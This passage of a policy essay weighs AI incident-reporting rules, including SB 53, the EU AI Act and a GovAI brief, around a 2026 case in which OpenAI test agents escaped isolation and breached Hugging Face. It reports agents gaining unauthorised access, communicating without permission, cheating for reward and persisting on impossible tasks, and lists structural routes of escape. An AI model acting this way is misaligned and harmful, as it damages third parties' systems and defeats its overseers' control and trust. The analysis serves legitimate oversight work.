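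Congress has several bills before it, none of which has become law. One would require companies to report dangerous AI behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor calls it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". Its trigger for reporting is based on behaviour, like the one California dropped. A Senate proposal would impose a duty of care and let the commerce secretary seek evidence that companies are taking precautions. CyberScoop has reported that another bill would create a federal body to investigate hacks by AI.

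### Would wider reporting work?

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, makes seven recommendations. Most of them correspond to something that went wrong, or could have, in the Hugging Face case:

| Recommendation | Possible effect in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | A report in late May, six weeks before the attack |
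| Include training, testing and internal use | No doubt in the EU about a model that OpenAI never released |
| Require independent investigation of serious events | Investigators, not OpenAI, decide which dates to examine |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Hugging Face learns sooner whose agents attacked it |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Records from May are certain to exist in August |
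| Try out legal protection for early, candid reports | OpenAI has less reason to wait until it is sure |
| Require a plan to fix failures, check it and share the lessons | An authority verifies that the new isolation works |

Near-miss reporting would probably have helped most, though it might not have helped. OpenAI's staff saw the signs in May, but the leaders who later handled the outage didn't understand what those signs meant. A law can't make a company report something it hasn't recognised, but a duty to report forces someone to decide whether each odd event qualifies. That decision might have brought the May observations to someone more senior.

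The usual objection is that an authority would receive too many reports. CyberScoop found that many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. OpenAI also sees many minor forms of cheating, such as agents looking up answers on public websites. If every such case were reportable, a small office would spend its time sorting them.

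An authority can manage large numbers of reports if it plans for them. NASA's confidential reporting system for American aviation receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, and its staff look for patterns instead of investigating each one. The number of AI reports would depend on what counts as a single event, so the July breach could produce one report or 700. A narrower trigger would also help. For instance, the law could require a report only when an agent obtains a login, a network connection or private data that its operator had not given it. Software that enforces an agent's limits can record these events automatically, so well-isolated systems would also be the easiest to report on. Cheating with a public website would not require a report if the agent had permission to browse.

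*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, identifies how to sort incident information as one of the main choices California faces in applying SB 53. It also calls for the state to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. These aims conflict less than they seem to, because a company could send a few lines about every near miss and a full account only when the authority asks for one.

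Confidentiality is a more serious objection. A useful report on an escape describes the flaws that allowed it, which an attacker could exploit before anyone fixes them. It may also reveal how a company trains its models. California therefore exempts incident reports from its public records law, and from January 2027 the state will publish only an annual summary without names. Removing names may not hide much when only a handful of companies build such models, and it can also remove detail that other developers need. The distinction from the NIST workshop suggests a solution, because an authority can receive the full report in confidence and share the lesson once the flaws are fixed.

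Companies also worry about legal liability, because a report on the July breach is in effect an admission that a company's software broke into someone else's computers. Merken and Scarcella note that prosecutors could argue a developer recklessly allowed an AI system to commit a crime, and a victim might use the report in a lawsuit. A company that expects this will have its lawyers write the report, or will find reasons to think the event does not have to be reported.

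GovAI suggests trying out safe harbours. Under the one in American aviation, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can normally avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A similar scheme for AI could prevent an authority from fining a company over what it promptly reported, while still allowing victims to claim for their losses and authorities to punish concealment. It would have to exclude repeat failures, or a company could avoid fines by reporting the same open connection every month without closing it.

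After the breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. The company has commercial reasons to favour wider reporting, since it already employs the investigators that a smaller rival would have to hire. The proposal may still be sound, but the burden on smaller rivals is a reason to keep the first report short.

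Independent investigation would cost much more than a short report, and people disagree about who should do it. Critics of the present arrangement told CyberScoop that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a few small research organisations and should use established security firms. Those firms would be better at reconstructing an intrusion, but METR and Redwood have more experience investigating why a model behaved as it did. The July breach required both skills. The choice of investigator matters less than ensuring that the developer can't limit the investigation.

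### Can the reports support a structural rule?

Supporters of reporting laws often present them as a way to gather evidence for later rules. Ziosi, for example, says SB 53 can generate evidence about risks, and AEI calls required transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Incident reports can serve this purpose only if they record why incidents happen.

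In software security, most CVE vulnerability records carry a CWE label for the type of weakness, so anyone can count how often a weakness recurs, even if some labels are wrong.

The AI laws differ widely in what they ask about causes:

| Rule | What the developer must record or do |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The date, why the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use |
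| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Investigate after reporting, and not alter the system beforehand in a way that could affect the search for causes |
| EU code of practice | The chain of events and a root cause analysis, including the model's outputs, the inputs and any safeguards that failed |
| American key practices | Collect, keep and analyse evidence, voluntarily |

An official reading California's form would learn that an agent had escaped, but not that its sandbox shared a service with a thousand others. The European code comes closest to what a rule-maker would need. It also covers patterns that the developer has noticed, such as data on near misses. But companies send these reports to the AI Office in confidence and in their own words. There is no shared list of causes that an analyst could use to match one company's "network misconfiguration" with another's "unintended egress".

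The CVE system will record only part of the July breach. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in software products, and OpenAI told the maker of one product about a flaw, so those flaws can receive CVE numbers and CWE labels. The arrangement that connected the agents to each other and to the internet will not get a number because it was not a product that anyone sold. The CWE catalogue also has no type for a test that gives an agent an impossible task and no acceptable way to stop.

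It would be fairly easy to start a list of structural causes using the cases of 2026. The list might include a hidden route from a test environment to the internet, a shared location where separate agents can write, permissions that a task does not need, and monitoring that doesn't cover the test. Causes in a model's conduct are harder to classify. OpenAI's four patterns (cheating for reward, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication and adopting other agents' goals) describe what the models did, and its explanations of how training produced these habits are still tentative. A regulator could require a company to close a route to the internet, but it could not yet specify the change in training that would stop a model from persisting on impossible tasks.

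A rule-maker may not need many incident reports. MITRE has tens of thousands of records, so it ranks weaknesses partly by frequency, but one well-described case can be enough to support a rule when the cause is clear and easy to remove. The October guidance appeared less than two months after OpenAI published its findings, and its advice on single-use infrastructure, communication between agents and indirect routes to outside systems closely fits that breach. OpenAI chose to publish those findings, which no American law required.
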